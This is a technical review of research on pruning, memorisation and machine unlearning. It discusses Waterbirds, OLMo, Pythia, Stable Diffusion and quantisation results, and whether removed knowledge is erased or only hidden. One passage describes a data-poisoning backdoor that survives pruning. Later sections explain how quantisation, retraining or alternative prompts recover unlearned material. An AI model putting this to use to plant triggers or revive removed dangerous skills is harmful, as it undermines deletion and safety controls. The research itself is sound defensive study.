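A network can get an unusual training example right by memorising it, without learning anything that helps with similar examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) investigates where in the network this happens. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, got more than 97% of these typical training images right, but only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land.

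They then zeroed between one and three channels, choosing those with the largest weights or the largest loss gradients. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 points on the minority groups and by at most 2.2 points on the majority groups. But by Tran and colleagues' argument, almost any disturbance should affect the minority groups more, whether or not they were memorised, because the network's predictions for them are less confident. Test images help to separate the two explanations, since the network can't have memorised them. Zeroing the three largest channels changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points in training and only 0.3 in testing, which points to memorisation. Zeroing the same channels changed accuracy on landbirds on water by 1.6 points in training and 2.2 in testing, so the result for that group doesn't point to memorisation. The minority groups are also very small.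 The Waterbirds dataset has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so the 10.7-point change represents six images.

You et al. removed the largest channels, whereas magnitude pruning starts with the smallest weights. So even if a few channels do hold memorised exceptions, this result gives no reason to expect ordinary pruning to erase those exceptions early.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, do give a reason, though for a different kind of cut. Suppose one direction in weight space matters to only one memorised image out of 1,000. If the loss along that direction has a curvature of 100 for that image and zero for the others, the average curvature is 0.1. A direction that every image uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. The memorised image's direction is therefore flatter on average,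 so a method that removes the flattest directions will remove it before the shared one.

To test this, they trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. They then removed the flattest directions from two layers. Afterwards, the network gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned enough about the mislabelled images to classify most of them correctly once pruning removed most of the memorisation.

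This method differs from ordinary pruning because each direction combines many weights, and it needs data because estimating curvature took 10,000 images. Merullo and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the weights, keeping the directions along which a weight matrix acts most strongly. It suppressed the wrong labels equally well and recovered the true label for 58.9% of the images. Size and average curvature therefore seem to give somewhat similar rankings, at least for directions. However, the researchers still used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit.

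### Memorised text in language models

In a language model, the same edit harms recitation of memorized text most and logical reasoning least. Merullo and colleagues applied it to three layers of OLMo-2 7B. The edited model kept 95 to 106% of the original score on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions with the source text supplied, 74 to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66 to 74% on arithmetic. It could still recite only 3 to 16% of the passages that the original model could recite word for word.

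Plain magnitude pruning gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest weights from finished Pythia models, without retraining, and prompted them with the openings of 5,000 training passages. The share that Pythia-12B completed word for word fell from 2.2% to 1.4%, averaged over sparsities of 35% and 45%, while perplexity rose from 7.42 to 8.20. Pruning only the attention layers reduced the share to 0.8% but raised perplexity to 10.79. The smaller models' figures are less reliable, because the same unpruned Pythia-410M reproduces about 1.5% of passages in the results for light pruning and 0.5% in those for heavier pruning.

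Word-for-word recitation is also an unusually strict measure. If a pruned model has a 95% chance of getting each word of a passage right, its chance of getting 32 in a row is $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, so it could fail four-fifths of its recitations while still getting nearly every word right. Tests of facts and reasoning are less strict, so part of the gap between them and memorised text comes from the scoring.

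In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) used ordinary text to choose attention heads that GPT-2-XL could do without, and switched off 729 of its 1,200 heads. Given the first 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of 5,590 memorised passages, the pruned model correctly produced the next 16 for only 315. Its perplexity on held-out text from the benchmark used to choose the heads improved from 10.08 to 9.16. As a control, switching off the same number of heads at random cut recitations further, to 140, but raised perplexity to 147. A badly damaged model also recites less, so a drop in recitation means little unless the rest of the model still works.

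The gap between the raw scores of the model's preferred next token and the runner-up fell from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorised passages, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on other text. This gap doesn't depend on the model getting a whole passage right, so it is better evidence than the counts are that pruning weakens memorised text in particular. However, the heads were chosen using data, and magnitude pruning might not be as selective.

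Some memorised text is much harder to remove than this suggests. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 simple stories, plus 100 further sequences repeated 128 times each. These sequences were ordinary stories in one version and contained strings of random tokens in the other. The researchers then tried two methods of finding and switching off the neurons responsible for the memorised text. One method removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the ordinary stories, and both did more harm to the model's general ability when the target was ordinary stories. A memorised passage that resembles the rest of the training data seems to depend on the same neurons as the rest. Unusual text may be the easiest to remove without other damage, so experiments that use it as a test case can make removal look easier than it is.

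### Common and rare facts

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that common facts go before rare ones in relative terms, the opposite of what the image results suggest. They compressed three language models of 8 to 9 billion weights in 35 ways each, including magnitude pruning, other pruning methods and storage at lower precision. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and divided the questions into thirds by how often people view the Wikipedia page of the person or thing each question is about.

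The compressed models still answered questions about popular subjects best. But in 104 of the 105 cases, they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on the least popular third than on the most popular third. When pruning removed half the individual weights, the share kept on the least popular third was 16.5 to 28.4 percentage points higher than the share kept overall. On another benchmark, Head-to-Tail, the same pattern held in only 82 of 105 cases, and the differences were smaller.

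Merullo and colleagues found that their edit reduced accuracy more on rarer facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original level. This doesn't outright contradict Wu and colleagues' result, because they compared subjects by popularity, while Merullo and colleagues removed flat directions from one model and compared kinds of fact, using a rough proxy for frequency.

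Guessing may also explain part of the difference. Some PopQA questions, such as those about a person's sport or religion, have few plausible answers. Suppose a model gets 45% of the popular questions and 15% of the obscure ones right, and 10 percentage points of each score come from guesses that pruning doesn't affect. If pruning destroys half of the real knowledge in each group, the score on popular questions falls to 27.5%, or 61% of the original, and the score on obscure ones falls to 12.5%, or 83% of the original. Obscure facts would seem more resistant to pruning even though both groups had lost the same share of real knowledge. This explanation is a conjecture, but it shows why retention rates are hard to interpret when the starting score is low.

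Wu and colleagues also found that even mild compression, such as removing 30% of the weights with Wanda, made models fail on 22 to 35% of the factual PopQA questions they had answered correctly before. Overall accuracy can hide these losses because the compressed model also answers some questions correctly that the original missed, much as stable ImageNet accuracy hid the PIEs. Confidence in the new wrong answers often stayed fairly high.

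### Reasoning

Reasoning usually holds up better than recall. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores on reasoning tasks stayed nearly flat in larger models such as OPT-30B until pruning reached 50 to 60%, while factual question answering dropped much more abruptly. Small recent models declined sooner. Arithmetic behaves more like recall. On a word problem about sheep from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

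Longer reasoning is more vulnerable to pruning, mainly because pruned models more often fail to finish. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned models that write out long working before they answer, mostly with a data-driven method called SparseGPT. On mathematics problems that the unpruned 7-billion-weight model had solved, raising sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the share of attempts that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically 13% of the way through. This fits He and colleagues' finding that pruned models did much worse when they had to write an answer than when they chose from a list.

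The pruned models kept repeating themselves. On a set of competition problems, after the 7-billion-weight model wrote one repetitive paragraph, the next was also repetitive 3% of the time without pruning and 33% of the time at 60% sparsity. Allowing four times as much text produced at most three more correct solutions in any setting. But when Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned model the original's working, up to the point where the original had stopped, it still assigned a probability above 92% to the marker that ends the working. At 70% sparsity that probability was only about 4%, so heavier pruning had also damaged the model's ability to recognize when to stop.

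## How far pruning can stand in for unlearning

Pruning and unlearning both remove some of a network's knowledge and leave the rest. Pruning may work as a rough substitute for unlearning because the two tend to affect the same kind of knowledge. Unlearning an example means removing only what the network could not have learned from the other examples. Such knowledge depends on few examples, and the results on memorised labels and text suggest that pruning tends to damage it early. Removing weights also leaves the network less room to store exceptions.

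The main objection is that magnitude pruning gives no control over what the network forgets. Suppose two people ask a company to delete their photographs. Magnitude pruning would remove the same weights for both requests. Retraining would produce a different network for each request, still influenced by the other person's photographs, and a single pruned network can't match both. To cover every possible request, it would have to forget everything that depends on a few examples, including exceptions it needs for unusual inputs. The remaining weights also keep their old values, which training on the deleted photographs helped to set.

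Some of what people want to delete is well supported by the training data. In one test, Jia and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small patch to 10% of the training images and giving those images a wrong label. The network learned to give that label to any image with the patch. The backdoor still worked 100% of the time at every sparsity they tried, and only further training on clean data weakened it. This test may not isolate the effect of pruning, because networks usually need retraining to stay accurate at high sparsity, and retraining on the poisoned images would preserve the backdoor. Even so, pruning shouldn't be expected to start by removing knowledge that a tenth of the training set supports.

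### Pruning first, then unlearning

Jia and colleagues' main proposal uses pruning only as preparation. They remove most of the weights by magnitude and then apply an existing unlearning method to the sparse network. They tried four such methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the network a little longer on the retain set alone, so that it loses the rest through neglect.
- Gradient ascent takes training steps backwards on the forget set, raising the loss there.
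- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, adjusted to how much each one matters for the retain set.
- Influence unlearning estimates from gradients and curvature how the weights would differ without the deleted examples, and shifts them accordingly.

Their mathematical argument concerns gradient ascent on a single example. If that example had affected only its own training step, adding its gradient back would undo it exactly. But the step also changed the weights from which every later step started, and gradient ascent leaves these knock-on effects in place. They bound the resulting distance from the retrained network by

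$$e(m) = O\big(\eta^2\, t\, \|m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0)\|\, \sigma(m)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of a training step, $t$ is the number of steps, and $\theta_t - \theta_0$ is how far training has moved the weights. The mask $m$ is 1 for each weight pruning keeps and 0 for each it removes, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The factor $\sigma(m)$ is the largest curvature of the loss among the kept weights. Removing weights shortens the distance and cannot raise the largest curvature, so the bound falls.

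Pruning may not reduce the distance between the initial and trained weights by much. If the weights started near zero and now follow a bell curve, the largest 5% hold about 28% of the sum of squares, so removing the other 95% would leave the distance at 53% of its old length. A lower upper bound on the error also doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the argument treats the pruning mask as fixed, as though the deleted example had no effect on which weights were kept.

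The experiments are more persuasive, at least for deleting a whole class. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and deleted either one of the ten classes or a random 10% of the images. They compared each result with a retrained network of the same sparsity on four measures: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test set, and the result of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a network's confidence whether an image was in its training data. These are the average gaps, in percentage points:

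| Unlearning method | One class, unpruned | One class, 95% sparsity | Random 10%, unpruned | Random 10%, 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.78 | 11.50 | 2.74 | 1.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.12 | 6.41 | 4.26 | 3.05 |
| Fisher forgetting | 5.32 | 1.98 | 5.08 | 4.50 |
| Influence unlearning | 5.41 | 1.10 | 4.07 | 3.08 |

Pruning helped fine-tuning the most. Fine-tuning's error on the deleted class rose from 22.5% to 73.6%, compared with 100% for the retrained network, so the sparse network still recognised over a quarter of the images it was supposed to have forgotten. Fine-tuning took two and a half minutes, compared with 43 for retraining. A plausible reason for the higher error is that a sparse network has less capacity. Fine-tuning never uses the deleted class, and the other nine classes probably need most of the remaining weights, so training on them overwrites more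 of what the network learned about the deleted one.

Sparsity also lowered the retrained network's test accuracy from 94.8% to 91.8%, so the sparse methods were trying to match a less accurate network. With gradient ascent, accuracy on the retain set dropped from 92.6% to 87.7%. The improvements were much smaller for random deletion, which is closer to an ordinary privacy request, and part of the average comes from a doubtful measure, the result of a membership inference attack. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that slightly changing the balance of training and test examples used for such an attack could move its result almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

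Jia et al. also combined pruning and unlearning in one step by adding a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values during fine-tuning, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. When they deleted a random 10% of images, the error on those images was 5.35%, almost the same as the retrained network's 5.41%, but test accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 94.4% for the retrained network. In all these experiments, pruning makes forgetting easier, but the unlearning step determines what is forgotten, and that step needs the forget set, the retain set or both.

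### Choosing the neurons to remove

A cut can have a target if examples help to choose it. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call their version selective pruning. They run a model on a forget set and a retain set, and record the average absolute activation of each neuron $n$ on each:

$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D} |z_n(d)|, \qquad \text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

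where $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on example $d$, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They remove the neurons with the highest scores. Suppose that one neuron averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.2 on other text, while another averages 2.0 and 1.6. The first scores 3 and the second 1.25, so the first goes, even though the second is more active on code. Removing the second would do more harm to everything else.

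In the main experiment the forget set was code from GitHub and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without its GitHub portion. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each cut, because other neurons sometimes take over a removed neuron's work. After 50 rounds none were left. They recorded how much further next-word accuracy had fallen on code than on general text at the most favourable round:

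| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In fully connected layers | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| In attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Choosing the best of 50 rounds afterwards slightly overstates the method's success, but the differences are far too large for that choice to explain them. The method also does considerable damage to other abilities. In the larger OPT-6.7B, an 80% loss of accuracy on code came with a 20% loss on general text, and a 35% loss on code came with a 5% loss on general text. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code while keeping general text. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that memorised passages are harder to remove cleanly when they resemble the rest of the training data.

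Pruning worked better on narrower targets. Removing 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, selective pruning reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero and accuracy on the other classes only from 89.8% to 89.4%. A network retrained without rockets scored zero on rockets and 90.1% on the other classes.

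Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, object that neurons serve several skills at once, so removing them must harm other abilities. They illustrate this with two neurons in the language model Gemma-2B that respond strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. Two neurons are weak evidence for a claim about whole models, and the score already accounts for shared use by dividing by activity on the retain set. But the losses on general text in OPT-6.7B suggest that the objection is right about broad skills like coding. One of Li and colleagues' alternatives leaves every weight in place and replaces the answer with a refusal when the model's internal activations fall in a region typical of the unwanted skill. It reduced performance on the target skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10% in most tests. This protects other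 abilities better because it removes nothing from the model, but the model therefore keeps the unwanted skill too.

Even when selective pruning works perfectly, it differs from unlearning in the strict sense, which removes only the influence of particular training samples. Pochinkov and Schoots define unlearning as removing an ability that a dataset exemplifies, such as programming. Their code samples need not come from the model's training data, and a model retrained without those samples could still program.

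### Pruning without naming a target

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconsciously Forget*, try to make an image generator produce less copyrighted material without listing the characters, films or people it should forget. Instead of scoring parts of the network on a forget set, they look for parts that ordinary images don't need. They attach an adjustable mask $M$ to the units of the generator FLUX and train the mask to minimise

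$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{1}{N}\big\|z_{\text{pruned}}(c) - z_{\text{original}}(c)\big\|^2 + \beta\,\frac{\|\hat\sigma(M)\|_1}{|M|}\right]$$

For each text prompt $c$, the first term compares the masked generator's final internal image representation, a list of $N$ numbers, with the original's. The second term measures how much of the network is still switched on ($\hat\sigma$ turns each mask value into a number between 0 and 1). A larger $\beta$ switches off more. The mask therefore keeps whatever helps reproduce the original's output on the training prompts and is likely to remove the rest. In the worked example of Wanda, calibrating on one input destroyed the other input's feature, an effect that Jin and colleagues use deliberately.

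Jin and colleagues trained the pruning mask on just 256 prompts from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, and used the language model GPT-4o to make sure that none involved copyrighted material. The method still needs data, and it isn't entirely free of a target, because someone has to decide which prompts count as neutral. Jin et al. also compared masks on different kinds of layer by testing them on prompts for copyrighted anime characters, and found that masking the fully connected and normalisation layers worked best.

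To measure the effect, they generated images from prompts about copyrighted subjects and used GPT-4o to check whether the images contained the protected content. They judged general image quality on ordinary captions from COCO and LAION using FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means the two are more alike.

| Mask | Units switched off | Anime | Comics | Films | Celebrities | FID on COCO | FID on LAION |
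|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 68.7% | 42.6% | 37.1% | 43.2% | 32.0 | 42.1 |
| Weak | 6.7% | 36.5% | 28.9% | 31.7% | 32.1% | 32.1 | 47.4 |
| Medium | 9.5% | 30.3% | 10.2% | 23.3% | 17.4% | 32.4 | 50.9 |
| Strong | 16.3% | 16.3% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 38.9 | 62.1 |

The medium mask seems to barely reduce image quality on COCO, but it clearly reduced quality on LAION, the source of the 256 prompts. A good score on one set of ordinary captions therefore doesn't guarantee that the generator's general ability has survived. The detection rates are also rough. A second model, LLaVA, detected protected content in 90.5% of the original generator's comic images, more than twice GPT-4o's figure. The rate for anime is 30.3% in the main results but 16.3% in the comparison of layers, apparently with the same medium mask. Even so, the rates from both models fell sharply in every category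 after pruning.

The method failed to remove nudity. The procedure doesn't mark nudity as unwanted, and the parts of the network that generate it evidently overlap with those used for the neutral prompts. The strong mask also unintentionally removed some neutral concepts from the generator. A small retain set can protect some knowledge, but which other knowledge is lost depends on how the network stores it.

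### The mask can carry the deleted data

Pruning can also preserve the influence of data, which is a problem when a company has already pruned a network and then receives a deletion request. Training on the deleted data helped determine which weights were large, and so which ones survived. Even if an unlearning method corrected every surviving weight perfectly, the pattern of zeros would still reflect the deleted data.

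Jia et al. compared ways of pruning. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training and removing weights, gave the best test accuracy, but the sparser the network, the less it forgot when fine-tuned. They attribute this to the pruning mask depending heavily on the training set, including the forget set. They recommend either pruning once by magnitude, which makes the mask less dependent on the training set, or SynFlow, which chooses the mask before training and without data.

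Xiao and colleagues treat the pruning mask as something to unlearn. They pruned one ResNet-18 trained on all the data and another trained without 5% of it, each to 60% sparsity, and found that about 58% of the removed positions overlapped. Two random cuts of 60% would share about 60% of their removed positions, or 43% if overlap is measured as a share of the positions removed in either network. If the 60% baseline applies, the overlap is near chance and may not reflect the influence of the deleted data. It would suggest that any retraining produces a largely unrelated mask, whatever the missing 5% contained. Comparing two networks trained on the same data in a different order would show whether the difference comes from the deleted data or from retraining.

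Their remedy, "un-pruning", works in five steps:

1. Give the removed weights non-zero values again, because most unlearning methods leave a weight at zero if it starts there.
2. Run an existing unlearning method on the full network.
3. Restore the removed positions whose weights are now largest.
4. Repeat these steps several times.
5. Prune the network back to its original sparsity.

The results depend almost entirely on the unlearning method in the second step. Xiao and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the resulting weights with those of a network they had retrained and pruned again. At 60% sparsity, the original pruned network had a divergence of 19.68. Un-pruning with Fisher forgetting reduced this to 16.85, but the other five methods left it between 19.32 and 19.68. One of them, WoodFisher, took under a minute instead of more than three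 hours, but didn't change the divergence at any of three sparsity levels.

The tests on larger problems also used WoodFisher. On ImageNet at 19% sparsity, 84% of the weights kept by either un-pruning or retraining were kept by both, compared with about 68% for random masks. For a vision transformer at 41% sparsity, the overlap was 46%, compared with 42% by chance. Without the original mask's overlap with the retrained mask for comparison, neither figure shows that un-pruning moved the mask in the right direction. Matching one retrained mask is also a questionable goal, since unlearning is formally defined as producing the same distribution of outcomes as retraining.

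Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, avoid the problem by pruning after the deletion request arrives and letting the request influence the mask. For each group of connected channels $g$, they compute

$$S_g = \sqrt{\frac{\|\nabla_g L_{\text{uniform}}(F)\|^2}{\|\nabla_g L(R)\|^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The numerator is the gradient, on the forget set $F$, of a loss that measures how far the network's predictions are from an even guess over all classes. The denominator is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the retain set $R$. A high score means changing the group affects the forget set much more than the retain set. The method first trains the network with an extra penalty that shrinks high-scoring groups. It then divides each group's usual pruning importance by its rescaled score, removes the least important groups, and trains what remains. Both rounds of training also include some gradient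 ascent on the forget set.

Tai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by deleting a random half of the training images and half of the channels in every layer of ResNet-18. Their most useful comparison is with a control that follows the ordinary pruning procedure and has no unlearning step:

| | Retrained, then pruned | Ordinary pruning | PruneForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on deleted images | 7.60% | 6.06% | 7.44% |
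| Error on new images | 7.80% | 6.99% | 7.78% |
| Average gap to the retrained network | 0 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Time in seconds | 1,518 | 556 | 594 |

The control still recognised the deleted images a little better than new ones, which is a trace of having trained on them. It was also more accurate than the retrained network on new images. Under the strict definition this counts against it, because the extra accuracy came from data it should no longer benefit from.

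The control, ordinary pruning, is still a strong competitor. When Tai and colleagues deleted five whole classes, it tied with PruneForget at an average gap of 0.07. When they deleted a random half of the images and removed 70% of the channels, it won by 0.08 to 0.44. It also did better in all six of the main classification tests on KL divergence, which compares each network's full predicted probabilities, not just its accuracy, with the retrained network's. But the control includes up to 200 passes through the training data. These evidently used only the retain set, because the control's error on deleted classes was 100% and its running time nearly halved when half of the data was deleted. Most of its apparent unlearning therefore probably comes from the long fine-tuning rather than the pruning.

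PruneForget's gains come partly from pruning and partly from training. Adding the score to the first round of training lowered the average gap from 0.78 to 0.41. Using the score to choose which groups to prune lowered the gap further to 0.34, and unlearning during the last round lowered it to 0.06. Replacing the score with a constant throughout brought the gap back up to 0.73, so choosing the right groups matters, though more for shrinking them than for the final pruning.

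The method is also sensitive to how often it takes an unlearning step. The worst of four settings gave a gap of 0.70, hardly better than the control. Tai and colleagues picked the best setting by comparing the results with the retrained network, which someone who needs PruneForget because retraining takes too much compute wouldn't have.

### Which sense of forgetting each use achieves

Magnitude pruning alone makes a network forget only in the broad sense. Even Pochinkov and Schoots's loose definition of unlearning requires something specific to forget, so Nie and colleagues' term "data-free unlearning" is misleading. Their detector, however, needs only a measurable loss.

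Selective pruning removes an ability, which Triantafillou and colleagues propose to call unlearning, as opposed to untraining. Jin and colleagues make a loosely defined kind of output less common and have no forget set to check the result against. Pruning before unlearning, un-pruning and PruneForget all aim at unlearning in the strict sense. PruneForget comes closest on average accuracy, but matching a few averages is much weaker than matching the distribution of retrained networks. We also can't tell from any of these accuracy figures whether the remaining weights still contain the lost knowledge.

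## Whether pruned knowledge is gone or only hidden

If pruning only makes knowledge hard to reach, that knowledge can come back. This matters a great deal to anyone who prunes a network to delete a photograph or a dangerous skill, but it doesn't matter for the detector.

A network often has more than one route to an answer. Suppose a model gives an answer when its score exceeds 1, and two neurons that respond to the question add 2 and 0.5 to that score. Pruning the first neuron's connection leaves a score of 0.5, so the model no longer gives the answer. But the second neuron still responds to the question, and raising its contribution from 0.5 to 1.1 would restore the answer.

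Some backup components start working without any retraining. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when the attention heads that retrieve information in language models were damaged, changes in other components compensated for part of the loss. This share was smaller in larger models. Pruning whole heads can also remove the backups, which leaves less to recover.

### Testing for hidden knowledge

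Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as which of two consecutive years an organisation was founded in. Let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. In other words, if the true answer had been the other year, the final weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so researchers fall back on linear classifiers and brief retraining.

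In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on random answers to two-option questions, which reduced it to guessing on some tasks. Linear classifiers could still use its internal features to separate right answers from wrong ones, about as well as before. A classifier's failure is weaker evidence than its success. Deeb and Roger note that classifiers do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful prompts, yet people can still extract the information with carefully written prompts.

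Brief retraining can recover information that a linear classifier misses. Lo, Cohen and Barez (*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, 2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names in text, then pruned the half of its neurons most associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how many of its labels are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. But the original training had taken only three passes, so the quick recovery may be mostly new learning. In a related model, DistilGPT2, the score also recovered fully after random pruning, although that took eight passes.

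Deeb and Roger's test avoids this problem. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Since the retraining facts don't reveal the test facts, any accuracy above chance must come from information still in the weights. With Llama 3 8B, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, for every unlearning method they tried that left the model's other abilities mostly intact. The 88% includes some lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but most of the knowledge had clearly only been hidden.

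A retrained network is a useful control in any of these tests. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), for example, compares how unlearned and retrained models respond to further training on harmless text. Ideally, this training would bring nothing back in the retrained model. Researchers can also compare features directly. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), Kim, Cha and Kim used several methods to make a ResNet-50 unlearn 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some of the unlearned networks were close to the retrained network in accuracy, but the features of all of them were more similar to the original network's than to the retrained network's. Some of this similarity is expected, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights while a retrained one starts from scratch. The comparison would be more convincing with a baseline for how much the features of two separately retrained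 networks differ.

### Memorised pictures that survived pruning

The clearest evidence that pruning can hide knowledge without removing it comes from image generators. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested two pruning methods meant to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from reproducing pictures in its training data, in *Finding Dori*. NeMo removes neurons that respond unusually strongly to the prompts for those pictures. The other uses Wanda's score in reverse, removing the weights that matter most for those prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues then checked whether inputs other than the original prompts could still produce the pictures, counting a picture as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts closely matched it.

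| Generator | Reproduced from original prompts | Reproduced from other inputs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 98% | – | 14.4 |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% | 15.2 |
| Wanda, 1% of weights in the chosen layers | 0% | 72% | 16.9 |
| Wanda, 5% | 0% | 8% | 25.5 |
| Wanda, 10% | 0% | 1% | 37.3 |

The same test reproduced at most 2% of pictures that the generator had not memorised, so the inputs weren't simply supplying the pictures. At the usual settings, pruning had cut the link between prompt and picture but left the picture in the weights. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the test reproduced 100% of the pictures after NeMo and 53% after Wanda, though it used only 32 pictures.

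Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that no small set of weights holds a memorised picture. Internal activations varied about as much between inputs that led to the same picture as between inputs that led to different pictures. The pruning methods use those activations to choose weights, so they chose different weights depending on the input.

Removing 10% of the weights stopped nearly all reproduction, but it is hard to tell erasure from general damage because images made from reworded versions of the memorised prompts also became much worse. Fine-tuning all the weights worked better. Only 2% of the pictures could still be reproduced, and FID improved slightly to 13.6. However, the fine-tuning used the same kind of input as the test, so it might work less well against a different kind.

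The experiments on memorised text in language models used only ordinary prompts, such as the opening of a passage, so they can't show whether pruning erased the text or only stopped those prompts from retrieving it. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (CVPR 2026) found that even the positions of the pruned weights, which are set to zero, can leak information about what the pruning removed.

### When pruning does lose information

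Pruning sometimes destroys information that further training can't easily replace. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) removed the smallest weights from pretrained language models, then fine-tuned the models and let the removed weights take new values. The models still did significantly worse on difficult tasks. They had as many adjustable weights as before, so the drop in performance must come from losing the old values, which the fine-tuning data couldn't restore. This doesn't show that any particular fact was gone, since other training data might have restored more.

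*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that compression mostly displaces knowledge. In its experiments, adding a suitable prompt restored performance on knowledge tasks at least about as well as training a small set of extra weights, with 21 times fewer added parameters. A short prompt can't hold many facts, so much of the missing knowledge must still have been in the model. The two results are compatible if compression destroys some knowledge and displaces some, in proportions that depend on the task and on how much of the model it removes.

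### Compressing a network that has unlearned

Compression can also reveal knowledge that unlearning has hidden. An early sign came from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), where pruning partly restored an ability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed from small models, though only under some training conditions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found a much larger effect with quantisation, which saves memory by rounding every weight to one of a few allowed values. There are 16 of these values with 4 bits and 256 with 8. They made a language model unlearn a set of BBC news articles, using either gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to avoid the forget set's answers. To protect other knowledge, they combined each method either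 with ordinary training on the retain set or with a penalty for changing the model's predictions there. The scores measure how closely the model's answers to questions about the articles match the correct ones:

| Model | Deleted articles, full precision | Deleted articles, 4-bit | Retained articles, full precision | Retained articles, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
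| Retrained | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent + prediction penalty | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO + retain training | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| NPO + prediction penalty | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

After 4-bit quantisation, all four unlearned models scored almost the same as the quantised original on both sets of articles. Quantisation had reversed both the unlearning and the damage that unlearning had done to other knowledge. The retrained model's score on the deleted articles barely changed, so quantisation doesn't create this knowledge. Across these articles and a second test on the Harry Potter books, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits, the latter apparently relative to the quantised original. Quantising to 8 bits changed little.

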